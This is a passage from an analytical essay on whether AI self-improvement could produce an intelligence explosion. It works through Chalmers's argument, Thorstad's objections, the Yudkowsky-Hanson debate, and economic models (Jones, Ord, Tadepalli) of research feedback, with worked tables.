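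A metaphor can still be useful if it helps people decide what to watch for. Vinge listed symptoms that should appear as the singularity approached. Automation would replace higher- and higher-level jobs, and radical ideas would become commonplace ever faster. Economists can track the first symptom. Marcus points to employers who cut staff, boasted of using AI, and are now quietly hiring again, which is slight evidence against the first symptom.

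Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told an audience at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok in October 2026 that the singularity had begun. The claim sounds like Altman's, but in the lecture, published as Clark (2026), *Import AI 477*, he explained that he meant AI will speed up science as a whole. He noted that for half a century, most countries have employed more researchers while each one has produced less. If Clark is right, output per human researcher should stop falling and begin to rise. He gave no probability and no date beyond "the coming years", but economists already measure output per researcher.

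Vinge also expected intelligent machines to create their successors on "a still-shorter time scale", so one possible measure is the time between model releases. Shivam reports that Anthropic took 444 days to get from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Opus 4, then 186 days to its next leading model, then 73. Each gap was about 40% as long as the one before. Had that continued, Anthropic would have released infinitely many models within about the next seven weeks. Instead, the gaps have averaged roughly 60 days across 2026. Companies also choose when to release a model and what to call it, so release dates don't show how much each model improved on the last.

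## The argument from feedback, premise by premise

Good's argument took only a few sentences and used no curve. In 2010 Chalmers expanded it into numbered premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which step fails. He defines AI as artificial intelligence that at least matches an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ is at least as far beyond that human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument goes:

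1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so the argument is nearly useless for setting a date. Each line also includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a shortage of energy or a decision not to build them. Chalmers doesn't define a defeater as anything that would prevent superintelligence, because the argument would then amount to little more than the claim that AI++ will arrive unless something prevents it.

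He considers a lack of will the most likely defeater. When he raised the subject at the West Point military academy, the cadets and staff agreed that the United States wouldn't block the research, because a rival might then get there first. The limits that OpenAI's leaders proposed in November 2026 would be a defeater if companies adopted them. They wouldn't refute any of the premises, because an agreement not to build something doesn't show that it can't be built.

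### Reaching human level and passing it

Chalmers gives two reasons to expect human-level AI. The first is that the brain is a machine, so engineers should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people should be able to produce it faster by using theirs. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom objected that evolution may have needed extraordinary luck. Our existence doesn't rule this out, because intelligent observers evolve only on planets that had whatever luck was needed. Chalmers accepted the objection and made simulation his main argument.

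In 2010 he would have been surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, since nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. The premise looks much more plausible now that AI helps settle problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

Going beyond human-level intelligence requires what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that developers can easily improve to get a more intelligent result. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but it isn't extendible, because parents can't easily improve the process to have more intelligent children. Brain simulation has a similar drawback, because a more exact copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. Machine learning, the method companies use, is extendible, and they have been extending it for years. An opponent could still hold that humans are about as intelligent as anything can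 be, but that would be an odd coincidence, given how recently evolution produced us.

### Does design ability improve too?

A machine could be more intelligent than any human and still be no better at designing machines. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) gives the example of Alan Turing. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was, but they were much worse at designing computers.

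Chalmers had already shown how to make the argument without the word "intelligence". It requires only an ability that amplifies itself, so that a system with more of it can create systems with still more. Programming ability is a plausible candidate. This version also doesn't require placing every mind on a single scale.

An explosion in programming ability matters to the rest of the world only if other abilities rise with it. Chalmers finds such a link more plausible for the ability to do science than for the ability to be happy. The link can be loose and indirect, because designers can build something that has an ability they lack, as chess programmers do when they write programs that beat them. Still, as Cunningham and colleagues warn, narrow capability can grow faster than broad capability. Even within AI research, METR found recent models only borderline at designing evaluations.

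### Do the gains stay proportional?

The argument depends most on the step from AI+ to AI++. This step assumes what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If people build a machine 10% more intelligent than themselves, the thesis implies that it can build one 10% more intelligent than itself, and so on. The 49th machine would be more than a hundred times as intelligent as the people who built the first. Chalmers suggests a hundredfold increase for AI++, assuming that such multiples mean something.

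In his 2012 reply to 26 commentaries, Chalmers called this thesis the key issue and was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators had focused on it. The computer scientist Drew McDermott had objected that shrinking gains can approach a limit. If a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain, then 2.5%, and so on, the machines never become more than about 21% more intelligent than people, however many generations they build. Chalmers answered that his argument requires a minimum gain at every step. The argument is therefore valid, but it depends on gains never shrinking below that minimum, which McDermott doubted.

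A teacher in an audience at Berkeley offered a parody of Good's argument. A "superteacher", better than any existing teacher at every part of teaching, would also be better at training teachers, so there would be a teaching explosion. The reasoning has the same form as Good's, but nobody expects a teaching explosion. A teacher who is 10% better than a colleague doesn't produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and the pupils' brains limit how much they can improve. Anyone who accepts Good's conclusion but rejects this one needs evidence that designing AI differs from teaching.

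Chalmers's evidence is thin. He says that a fairly small advantage in design ability over an average person let Turing design a computer, while the average person would design nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the very start of computing, before anyone had used up the easy ideas. He also doubts that the advantage was small.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky looks for better evidence by treating the problem as one of investment. He asks what return a system gets when it spends its thinking on improving its own thinking. He borrows the letter *k* from nuclear engineering, where it is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. If *k* is below one, each improvement leads to a smaller one and the process dies out. If *k* is slightly above one, the result is something like ordinary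 economic growth. An explosion needs a *k* well above one and a short time between rounds of improvement.

His main evidence comes from fossils. If each gain in intelligence were much harder to achieve than the last, evolution should have slowed down as our ancestors became cleverer. But it didn't take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. Brains also grew about fourfold over some five million years. A human brain uses a fifth of the body's energy, and evolution would have kept it smaller if the benefits of extra thinking had stopped outweighing the energy it used.

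One objection is that much of our advantage over chimpanzees comes from language, which lets people build on what others have discovered, and a species can acquire language only once. Yudkowsky doubts that a species as young as ours has already crossed every important threshold. For example, AI systems might copy complete skills from one to another, which people can't do. That is a fair reply, but the fossil record can't show what happens above human intelligence, though it is good evidence that returns didn't collapse on the way up to it.

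### One system or a whole economy

In late 2008 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated in blog posts whether one AI could do the work of a research economy. Yudkowsky thought that a single project might build an AI that improved itself until it was far ahead of everyone else, which could take days or years. Hanson expected the whole economy to speed up. In his scenario, companies run software copies of scanned human brains, so they can add skilled workers as quickly as they can buy computers. The world economy then doubles in months or less instead of every fifteen years or so, but no single system accounts for much of the growth.

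Yudkowsky considers running extra copies of a mind the least valuable use of computing power. He argues that faster, larger or better-designed minds should achieve more, just as no number of chimpanzees could do one engineer's job. Hanson replied that leaving such minds out of his formal model didn't mean he thought their effects were negligible.

Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about method. Hanson prefers the "outside view", which means predicting an outcome from how similar cases turned out and ignoring the details of the case at hand. For example, people predict when they will finish their Christmas shopping more accurately by remembering last year's date than by imagining this year's trip. For an intelligence explosion, Hanson uses four past jumps in growth, which came with animal brains, humans, farming and industry. From their timing he calculated that another jump might already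 be due. Yudkowsky objects that everyone chooses different cases. Kurzweil chose Moore's law, and one online critic chose prophecies of a new world, none of which has come true.

Yudkowsky models his argument on the Lucas critique, named after the economist Robert Lucas. Economists had observed that unemployment in the United States tended to fall when inflation rose. When policymakers let inflation rise to reduce unemployment, employers and workers came to expect the inflation, and the relationship changed. A pattern may not hold once the conditions behind it change. Moore's law comes from a period when human engineers, all thinking at about the same speed, designed the chips. Yudkowsky imagines engineers who think a million times faster, so that they could do as much thinking in about 21 hours as ordinary engineers could in the time between Socrates's birth and Turing's death. It would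 be strange to expect them to still take eighteen months to design their next chip.

The critique is a strong reason to think that the old curve would not hold, but it doesn't supply a new one, and nobody had measured *k* for thinking. Hanson's argument is stronger here. He warned that inventing new abstractions is far too easy, and that they should first prove useful on familiar cases.

Events since then have not clearly favoured either side. Anthropic runs tens of thousands of AI agents at once, much like the workforce Hanson described, which money can multiply. Those agents come from new designs rather than brain scans, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expected. But no project has pulled far ahead of the rest. In the autumn of 2026, leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic were two points apart on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a gap equivalent to less than half a doubling of training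 computation. To pull far ahead, one company's AI would have to improve faster from its own discoveries than its rivals improve from everyone's discoveries.

### Waiting for experiments

A mind that thinks a million times faster still has to wait for the results of its experiments. Some critics therefore argue that fast thought is of little use without equally fast sensors and machinery, and Yudkowsky accepts that these have improved more slowly than computers. He answers that an AI would choose improvements that don't depend on them. It could rewrite its software or rent more computers, and leave chip factories for later. Small, quick gains are better than large, slow ones if the AI can use each gain to make the next. An improvement of 0.1% every hour compounds to more than 6,000-fold in a year, far more than a single hundredfold improvement that takes the whole year.

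This assumes that the quick gains keep coming. Hourly improvement for a year would take 8,760 improvements in a row, and the AI would have to find and test each one within the hour. Today's systems get their abilities from training, and researchers usually have to try a new training method to find out whether it works, using chips that other experiments also need. The objection is therefore stronger against today's systems than against the self-rewriting program that Yudkowsky had in mind. AI could still speed up progress by choosing better experiments or learning more from small ones.

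### Thorstad's five objections

Thorstad argues against a more ambitious claim than the one Chalmers defends. He rejects the claim that self-improving AI will *quickly* become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human, through a long period of accelerating growth. He gives five reasons to doubt it.

He begins by arguing that the claim that growth will be so fast and last so long is extraordinary and needs extraordinary evidence. He is right about the claim as he states it, but a smaller claim needs less evidence. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which the philosopher Will MacAskill co-wrote, argues that AI could bring a century of technological progress in a few years. Such progress wouldn't require a mind as far above ours as ours is above a mouse's.

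Good ideas also become harder to find as research proceeds. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the most easily fooled fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States, and by the 2000s it produced less than one. He also cites computing, where the productivity of chip research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. An AI doing research would face the same problem, because the easier ideas would already have been found.

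That example weakens the argument less than it seems to. The number of components on a chip doubled about every two years, or 21 to 22 times over the period. An 18-fold increase in research effort was enough to sustain that pace, so each doubling took only about 14% more effort than the last. If each doubling of AI's ability increased research effort by more than that, progress would speed up even as ideas got harder to find. But the 14% applies to chips, and the figure for AI algorithms could be much higher.

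Thorstad then turns to bottlenecks. If an AI speeds up nine-tenths of a process without limit but can't speed up the rest, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. For the same reason, the invented lab could never release a model in less than eight months. Defenders can reply that ten times faster is still a lot, and that researchers look for ways around a bottleneck. Yudkowsky remarks that an intelligent system will try to overcome an obstacle, unlike uranium bricks, which don't try to push the control rod back out. But the attempt may fail, and a defender of very fast growth has to show that the AI would succeed every time.

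The fourth objection concerns physical limits. The transistors on the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and packing more of them together risks overheating the chip. Chalmers and Yudkowsky both accept that such limits exist, but they would stop an explosion near human level only if human brains were already close to them. Brains aren't close, since nerve signals, for instance, travel at less than a millionth of the speed of light.

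Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33-million-fold in fifty years, but few people would say computers became 33 million times as intelligent. In chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding, exponential growth in computation has brought only linear gains. In chess and Go, the gains look linear partly because they are measured on the Elo scale.

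Thorstad invited his opponents to name a measure that had grown exponentially, and METR has since published one. The time horizons METR measures have grown five- to sevenfold a year, faster than training computation, which has grown fourfold, but more slowly than effective compute, which also accounts for better algorithms. So Thorstad seems right that more hardware alone brings poor returns. But researchers also improve algorithms. Yudkowsky cites a chess program that used about a fifth of the computation of IBM's Deep Blue and was rated 500 points higher.

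### Extrapolation inside the mechanism

On 2 December 1942, the physicist Enrico Fermi had a control rod pulled out of a pile of uranium and graphite in Chicago, a little at a time. After each pull, the neutron count rose and then levelled off. Anyone with only the graph would have expected the same after the last pull, but Fermi announced beforehand that the count would keep rising. It doubled every two minutes until his team shut the reaction down 28 minutes later. The multiplication factor *k* was 1.0006. The doubling took two minutes only because a small share of the neutrons were released late. Without that delay, it would have taken a tenth of a second.

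Fermi could predict better than someone extrapolating from the graph because he understood how neutrons behave in uranium. Yudkowsky, who tells the story, concedes that nobody understands thinking that well. Chalmers's argument is valid, but its conclusion depends on its premises, and the proportionality thesis has to hold over a range of intelligence that nobody has observed. Anyone who uses the argument to predict AI++ is therefore also extrapolating, though from a relation between successive generations of AI rather than from Kurzweil's trend over time.

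The table shows how sensitive the result is to how each later gain compares with the one before it, which varies from row to row. In every row, the first machine is 10% more capable than its human designers.

| Each gain compared with the last | Capability after 5 generations (humans = 1) | Capability after unlimited generations |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 1.61 | No limit |
| 2% smaller (10%, 9.8%, 9.6%...) | 1.58 | About 130 |
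| 5% smaller (10%, 9.5%, 9.0%...) | 1.54 | About 7 |
| Half as large | 1.21 | 1.21 |

With five generations of data, a forecaster could easily identify the last row but could hardly tell the first three apart, even though they lead to very different outcomes. Forecasters have the same trouble with the early part of an S-curve.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) argues from a mechanism, but the argument relies on a historical trend. Bostrom supposed that AI becomes easier to improve as it becomes more capable, and supported this by assuming that systems had doubled in capacity every eighteen months while human effort stayed roughly constant. Thorstad points out that the effort needed for chip research had in fact grown eighteenfold. With that correction, the historical record counts against Bostrom's supposition. But the example also shows an advantage of arguing from a mechanism.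 Because Bostrom had stated a specific relation, a critic could check it against existing records without waiting for the forecast date.

Trend extrapolation and the feedback argument are fragile in different ways. The trend in AI progress depends on budgets, chips, researchers and the difficulty of research, and a change in any of them can alter it. AI taking over the research would be a very large change. The feedback argument can survive a fall in budgets or a delay of decades, and researchers can test its central relation whenever one model helps to build the next. But it extrapolates much further beyond the evidence. Extending METR's trend by a year adds two or three doublings to the seven or so observed since late 2023, while getting to AI++ in steps of 10% takes 49 generations beyond human level, none of which has happened yet.

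For the next year or two, then, the curve is probably the safer guide. Forecasts of the period after AI takes over most of the research have to rely on the feedback relation, and the number of generations for which it must hold depends on the claim. In any of the first three rows, it takes five generations to reach a machine about 50% more capable than its human designers. Reaching a machine a hundred times as capable takes 49 generations if the gains stay the same and about 144 if each gain is 2% smaller than the last. If each is 5% smaller, no number of generations is enough.

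## When a feedback loop speeds up and when it stops

A new generation of AI speeds up research only if its contribution outweighs the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Economists compare these two effects with an equation that several recent models of an intelligence explosion use as their starting point. Comparing two numbers in the equation shows whether gains shrink from one generation to the next.

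### Jones's law

The economist Charles Jones proposed the equation in 1995 to explain technological progress in the economy as a whole:

rate of improvement = δ · *L*^λ · *A*^(1−β)

- *A* is the level of technology. In models of AI research it usually stands for algorithmic efficiency.
- *L* is the amount of research labour.
- δ (delta) is a constant that reflects how productive each researcher is.
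- λ (lambda) is at most 1 and allows for duplicated work, which economists call "stepping on toes". If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.6, they make it only about 1.5 times as fast.
- β (beta) is above 0 and allows for ideas getting harder to find, the "fishing-out" effect. If β is 0.5, then once *A* has risen fourfold, the same researchers achieve only half the percentage growth they did before.

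With a fixed number of researchers, technology keeps improving, but by a smaller percentage each year. Steady exponential growth requires more and more researchers. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, each doubling of *A* takes about 78% more research labour than the last.

The fraction λ/β is the *return to research*, the percentage gain in efficiency that a one percent rise in research effort eventually yields. It is 1.2 in this example. For the computer chips that Thorstad discussed, the number of components doubled 21 or 22 times while research effort rose eighteenfold (about four doublings), so the return was about five.

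### When AI supplies the labour

Jones thought technology had kept growing exponentially because it supported a growing population, and so a growing number of researchers. AI could shorten this route. If better algorithms let the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, the labour force has doubled and nobody has had to raise or train anyone. Ord writes this as *L* = *C* · *A*, where *C* is the computing power that runs AI researchers. Putting *C* · *A* in place of *L* gives:

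rate of improvement = δ · *C*^λ · *A*^(1+λ−β)

Suppose *C* stays fixed, because new chip factories take years to build. The percentage growth rate is then proportional to *A*^(λ−β). It rises as AI improves if λ is larger than β, stays constant if they are equal, and falls if λ is smaller. So progress accelerates only if the return to research is above one.

A toy model in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* shows the same balance. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and after two papers the lab has doubled its efficiency, so its chips can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, two researchers need three months for the first and four researchers need four and a half months for the second. Each doubling takes 50% longer than the last, so progress keeps slowing.

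Now suppose the first doubling takes two papers, the second three, the third four and a half, and so on, with each taking one and a half times as many as the last. The intervals shrink from two months to one and a half, then to just over one, and any number of doublings takes less than eight months in total. Ideas get harder to find in both versions, but the loop accelerates if each doubling takes less than twice as many papers as the last.

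The letter *r* has different meanings in papers on this subject. Ord uses it for the exponent, 1+λ−β. Forethought uses it for the return to research, as do Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) write φ (phi) for 1−β and don't use *r*.

| Source | Quantity | Progress accelerates if | Value when λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5 |
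|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | *r* = 1+λ−β | *r* is above 1 | 1.1 |
| Forethought; Chan and colleagues | *r* = λ/β | *r* is above 1 | 1.2 |
| Whitfill and Wu | φ+λ | the sum is above 1 | 1.1 |

These conditions are equivalent, but the same exponent can correspond to different returns. An exponent of 1.1 corresponds to a return of 1.2 here, but to a return of 2 if λ is 0.2 and β is 0.1.

Whitfill and Wu also ask what happens if research needs computing power for experiments. If more thought can make up for fewer experiments, for example by designing them better, the condition in the table still holds. If it can't, extra AI researchers wait for the same chips, and the loop dies out unless φ is above 1. But a φ above 1 would mean that ideas were getting easier to find, so progress would explode even with a fixed number of human researchers, which they find fairly implausible.

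Forethought replies that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If a laptop could train a model as large as GPT-3, every researcher with a laptop could run experiments of that size. This reply works if experiments can stay the same size, but not if researchers have to test ideas on models nearly as large as the latest ones, because labs would use the same efficiency gains to make those models larger.

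### Three loops that start alike

Imagine three labs whose AI systems do all the research. Each lab's efficiency initially grows at a rate that would triple it in a year, and λ is 0.6 in all three. Ideas get harder to find at slightly different rates across the labs, so the exponents are 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1.

| | Exponent 0.9 | Exponent 1.0 | Exponent 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return to research | 0.86 | 1 | 1.2 |
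| Time to double | 0.65 years | 0.63 years | 0.61 years |
| Time to a tenfold gain | 2.4 years | 2.1 years | 1.9 years |
| Time to a thousandfold gain | 9.1 years | 6.3 years | 4.5 years |
| Time to a millionfold gain | 27 years | 12.6 years | 6.8 years |
| Time to infinity | Never gets there | Never gets there | 9.1 years |

The slowest lab completes its first doubling only 16 days after the fastest. After a year, the gains are 2.8-fold, 3-fold and 3.2-fold. Nobody could reliably tell these apart with today's methods, since estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency grows range from about 2.5 to six times a year. Yet the equation for the third lab gives an infinite gain at about the time the first lab reaches a thousandfold gain.

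A loop with a return below one can still be fast. Forethought gives an example in which the return is 0.7 and efficiency is doubling every month when AI takes over the research. Each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but efficiency rises about thirtyfold in ten months.

A lab's speed is therefore weak evidence of whether its progress feeds on itself. If the lab with the exponent of 0.9 started at a tenfold gain per year, it would reach a thousandfold gain in 4.3 years, slightly sooner than the lab with the accelerating loop. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) reaches the same conclusion with a "reproduction number" like the one epidemiologists use. This number is the research productivity that an improvement feeds back, divided by the extra difficulty of the next improvement. In Jones's model it equals λ/β. Extra money, chips or staff can speed up progress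 without changing this number.

Burtsev adds that a group of labs can cross the threshold when none of them would alone. Suppose each improvement at one lab leads, on average, to 0.6 further improvements there and, because the labs copy each other, 0.5 at a rival. If the rival's improvements have the same effects, each lab's own loop is below one, but each improvement leads to 1.1 more across the pair. Measurements inside a single company could miss this.

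### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

With an exponent of 1.1, each doubling takes about 93% as long as the one before. Intervals that shrink by a fixed percentage add up to a finite total, which here is 9.1 years. The total is finite for every exponent above 1, even 1.001, so in the standard model any growth that stays faster than exponential reaches infinity on a definite date.

Ord shows that this comes from the choice of formula. Economists raise *A* to a power because it is convenient, but other formulas behave differently. If the rate of improvement is proportional to *A* log *A*, for example, the percentage growth rate rises in proportion to the number of doublings so far. The doublings then shorten like the earlier series of twelve, six, four and three months, which has no finite total. If *A* were 10 one year and 100 the next, it would reach 10,000 in the third year and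 100 million in the fourth. It would eventually outgrow any exponential but remain finite at every date.

*A* log *A* could describe a population of AI researchers who learn a little from one another, so that each one's output rises with the logarithm of their number. In a 2003 exchange with Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec, Kurzweil preferred this formula because he couldn't see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. Ord considers it plausible but fragile, since a small fishing-out effect would invalidate it.

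Ord tests a formula for a singularity by adding up the time that each small gain in *A* takes. If the total time for unlimited gains is finite, the formula has a singularity. Suppose a measure of AI rises by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. If the monthly growth rate kept rising by 10 percentage points, the measure would grow about 310-fold in a year but never become infinite. A hyperbola fitted to the same three months would still give a date for a singularity.

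### The time it takes to go round the loop

In Jones's equation, every improvement speeds up research immediately. In a real lab, somebody has to find the improvement, test it, train a model and put that model to work. Ord compares this feedback to the howl of a microphone too close to its loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps. Those steps are too short to matter much, but a step in AI research can last for months.

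The length of a step is the *generation time*. If it has a minimum, however short, the loop can't reach infinity by any date, because it completes only a finite number of steps before then and each step adds a finite amount. Suppose a lab releases one model a year and each model's efficiency is the square of the previous model's. Starting from 2, efficiency reaches 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and, after five years, 4.3 billion. In the fifth year it doubles every 23 days on average. The doubling time keeps shrinking towards zero, but efficiency is still finite in every year.

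Now suppose each model scores only one point higher than the last but takes half as long to build: 12 months, then six, then three. The lab completes infinitely many models within two years, and the score passes every finite level. Ord proves that a singularity in such a loop requires the generation times to have a finite total and the gains to add up without limit. If the generation times shrink too slowly to have a finite total, larger gains can't produce a singularity.

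The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff worked out an early example of such a loop in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). In his model, the cost of computing halves every four years while people do the research. Once there is as much artificial research labour as human, the cost halves every two years, and it falls faster still as more AI researchers are added. Depending on how much people spend on the machines, his equations reach infinity after about 4.5, 11 or 21.5 years.

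Ord gives a version with simpler numbers, in which AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. Because the researchers run on those computers, they then think twice as fast, and the next doubling takes one year. The one after that takes six months, and so on, so the speed becomes infinite after four years.

Moravec later found that speeds don't have to double with each generation for an endless series of machine generations to finish in a finite time. If successive generations run at one, four, nine, 16 and so on times the original speed, and the first takes two years, all of them together take about 3.3 years. If they run at one, two, three, four and so on times the original speed, the total time grows without limit.

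Solomonoff's equations leave out the fishing-out effect, but adding it would change little. Chip researchers needed about 14% more effort for each doubling, so each interval in Ord's version would be 57% as long as the last, instead of 50%. Growth would become infinite after about 4.7 years instead of four. The bigger problem is that engineers who think twice as fast can't build a chip factory twice as fast. Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations break down near that point, but he thought a hundredfold gain over the 11 years was very likely.

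For AI software, training is probably the slowest step. Chan and colleagues report that training runs can take three months or more, though developers can improve an existing model repeatedly without starting from scratch. Forethought argues that training would delay an explosion but not prevent it. If algorithms became 30 times more efficient, a lab could use part of the gain to shorten a two-month run to 20 days and the rest to train a model with ten times as much effective compute. Repeating this could bring the length of a run close to zero.

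At that exchange rate, though, getting from two months to one day would take about a 320,000-fold gain in efficiency. Forethought's reply shows that training time need not stop the loop early on. Ord is more convincing about the long run, where he expects each kind of loop to reach a minimum length. Some loops, such as an AI rewriting the software around it, are already very short, but Ord thinks they would soon run out of improvements if the model itself didn't change.

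A minimum generation time also limits how much a lab can speed up the loop by spending more. In Burtsev's model, the effect of an extra improvement is multiplied in each cycle by at most the reproduction number, however many chips and researchers the lab adds. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a six-month cycle, the effect grows at most 2.25-fold a year. To go faster, the lab would have to shorten the cycle or strengthen the feedback.

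### Acceleration ends before growth does

In the invented lab from earlier, the interval between models falls from 12 months towards a minimum of eight. Suppose each model is three times as efficient as the last. Efficiency grows threefold a year at first, and growth is super-exponential while the shrinking interval raises that yearly rate. Near the eight-month minimum, the interval can barely fall further, so the rate settles at about 5.2-fold a year and growth becomes exponential.

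Ord finds this pattern plausible for AI as a whole, and describes four phases:

1. People do the research, and capability grows exponentially at their pace.
2. AI takes over more of the work and the generation time falls. The growth rate climbs.
3. The generation time reaches its minimum. Capability keeps growing exponentially at the pace of machines.
4. Capability approaches a ceiling and levels off.

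A hyperbola might fit the second phase very well and still predict the third badly. Progress in the third phase could be far too fast for society to keep up with, even though it had stopped accelerating. If AI made research ten times faster and nothing else changed, each year would bring what human researchers would have achieved in a decade.

In the last phase, intelligence explosions could end at very different levels of capability. Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world, and couldn't predict every chaotic system. Ord thinks an explosion might stop well short of that, because silicon chips or neural networks can do no better or because no training data exist for some skills. The first system might also have flaws that its successors can't escape. So we can't assume that an explosion would produce a perfectly rational mind.

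If hardware is fixed, the return to research must fall to zero by the time software reaches its physical limit. The loop stops amplifying itself earlier, when the return drops below one. In an example based on one of Burtsev's equations, the ease of finding improvements falls with the square of the remaining room for improvement, measured on a logarithmic scale. If the reproduction number starts at two, it drops to one when half the room is gone. With room for a millionfold gain, self-amplification would therefore end after a thousandfold gain. A new approach to AI could create more room for improvement and restart self-amplification.

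Forethought doubts that the limit to progress is close to human level. It argues that an explosion is more likely if AI systems that can do all the research arrive early, before researchers have made much of the progress that is possible.

### What a measured return leaves open

Labs can measure returns only over the range of capability they have already covered. Whether growth has a singularity also depends on the range nobody has seen. Ord therefore concludes that, without a strong assumption about the formula, such measurements can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion.

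Suppose one lab measures an exponent of 1.1 until its efficiency has risen tenfold, after which the exponent drops to 0.9. A second lab measures 0.9 over the same range, then finds a better approach that raises the exponent to 1.1. Both start at a rate of one tripling per year. Early on, the first lab seems to be exploding and the second fizzling. Yet the first reaches a thousandfold gain only slightly sooner, in about 6.1 years rather than 6.6, and in the standard model only the second ever reaches infinite efficiency, after about 14 years.

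Ord still counts a measured exponent above 1 as some evidence for an explosion, and one below 1 as some evidence against. He would add measurements of how the exponent is changing and how far the generation time can fall, and he suggests requiring leading labs to report their generation times. Unlike returns, which are hard to estimate near the threshold, a lab can read its generation times from its own records. (Whether *A* should stand for efficiency, for capability or for the logarithm of either is a separate difficulty.)

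### Why efficiency and capability need each other

Replacing *L* with *C* · *A* treats research labour as something a lab can increase just by running more copies. Ord remarks that this describes an explosion of labour rather than of intelligence. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, illustrates the objection with Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. If labour simply adds up, some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Radford, which is hard to believe.

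Tadepalli therefore splits research into many tasks and distinguishes two kinds of progress. *Capability* is the share of the tasks that AI can do at all. *Efficiency* is how much work each chip produces on those tasks. The tasks complement one another, so even a lot of programming can't fully make up for a lack of good experimental designs.

The table applies Tadepalli's formula to an invented lab with 100 human researchers. It gives the lab's output as the number of human researchers who would produce the same amount without AI. (The calculation sets the model's measure of how well one task can stand in for another to 0.5, close to the value Tadepalli uses.)

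| | AI can do half of the tasks | AI can do 99% of the tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Chips do the work of 900 researchers | 360 | 1,000 |
| Chips do the work of 90,000 researchers | 400 | about 84,000 |

If people still have to do half of the tasks, making AI a hundred times more efficient raises output only from 360 to 400. The people become the bottleneck, so even unlimited AI labour wouldn't raise output above 400. If AI becomes more capable but not more efficient, the chips have to cover nearly all the tasks but still do only the work of 900 researchers, so with its 100 people the lab can't exceed 1,000. With both improvements, output rises more than two-hundredfold.

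Acceleration can therefore sustain itself only if the returns for efficiency and capability are both above one. A higher return for one doesn't make up for a shortfall in the other. Based on Tadepalli's estimates, efficiency is more likely to be the bottleneck.

The result also weakens Thorstad's objection about bottlenecks. In Tadepalli's model, the share of research left to people keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, and progress can still accelerate if that share shrinks fast enough. With the value of 0.5 used in the table, each halving of the human share quadruples the maximum a lab could produce with unlimited AI labour. A lab that has automated 90% of its research therefore can't be sure that the remaining 10% will prevent an explosion, because that share may soon fall to 5%.

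But the model counts only the chips that run AI researchers. Labs also need chips to run experiments and train new models, and a shortage of those could stop the loop even if both returns are above one.

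## How strong the feedback in AI research is today

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues used published figures to estimate whether AI research had already reached self-sustaining acceleration. They concluded that it had not, though the feedback seemed to be getting stronger. Their estimate is the product of three numbers, and researchers' values for one of them differ enough to reverse the conclusion.

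### Three numbers multiplied

Each of the three numbers is the elasticity of one step in the feedback loop, meaning the percentage change in one quantity when another changes by one percent. With staff and chips fixed, progress accelerates if the product of the three is above 1.

| Step | Elasticity | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Research effort to algorithmic efficiency | 1 | Both have roughly tripled each year |
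| Algorithmic efficiency to capability | 6.5 | Epoch's data on training compute and the ECI |
| Capability to research effort | Must exceed 0.15 | Almost no direct evidence |

The 1 in the top row is the return to research. Cunningham and colleagues calculate it by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. They use a 2024 study's figure for efficiency, a threefold gain each year. They assume that research effort also tripled each year, because staff at leading labs grew two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips grew 3.3-fold a year.

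The first two elasticities multiply to 6.5, so the third has to be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means that each extra ECI point must raise the natural logarithm of research effort by about 0.15, which is an increase of about 17%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 had made its research about 17% more productive.

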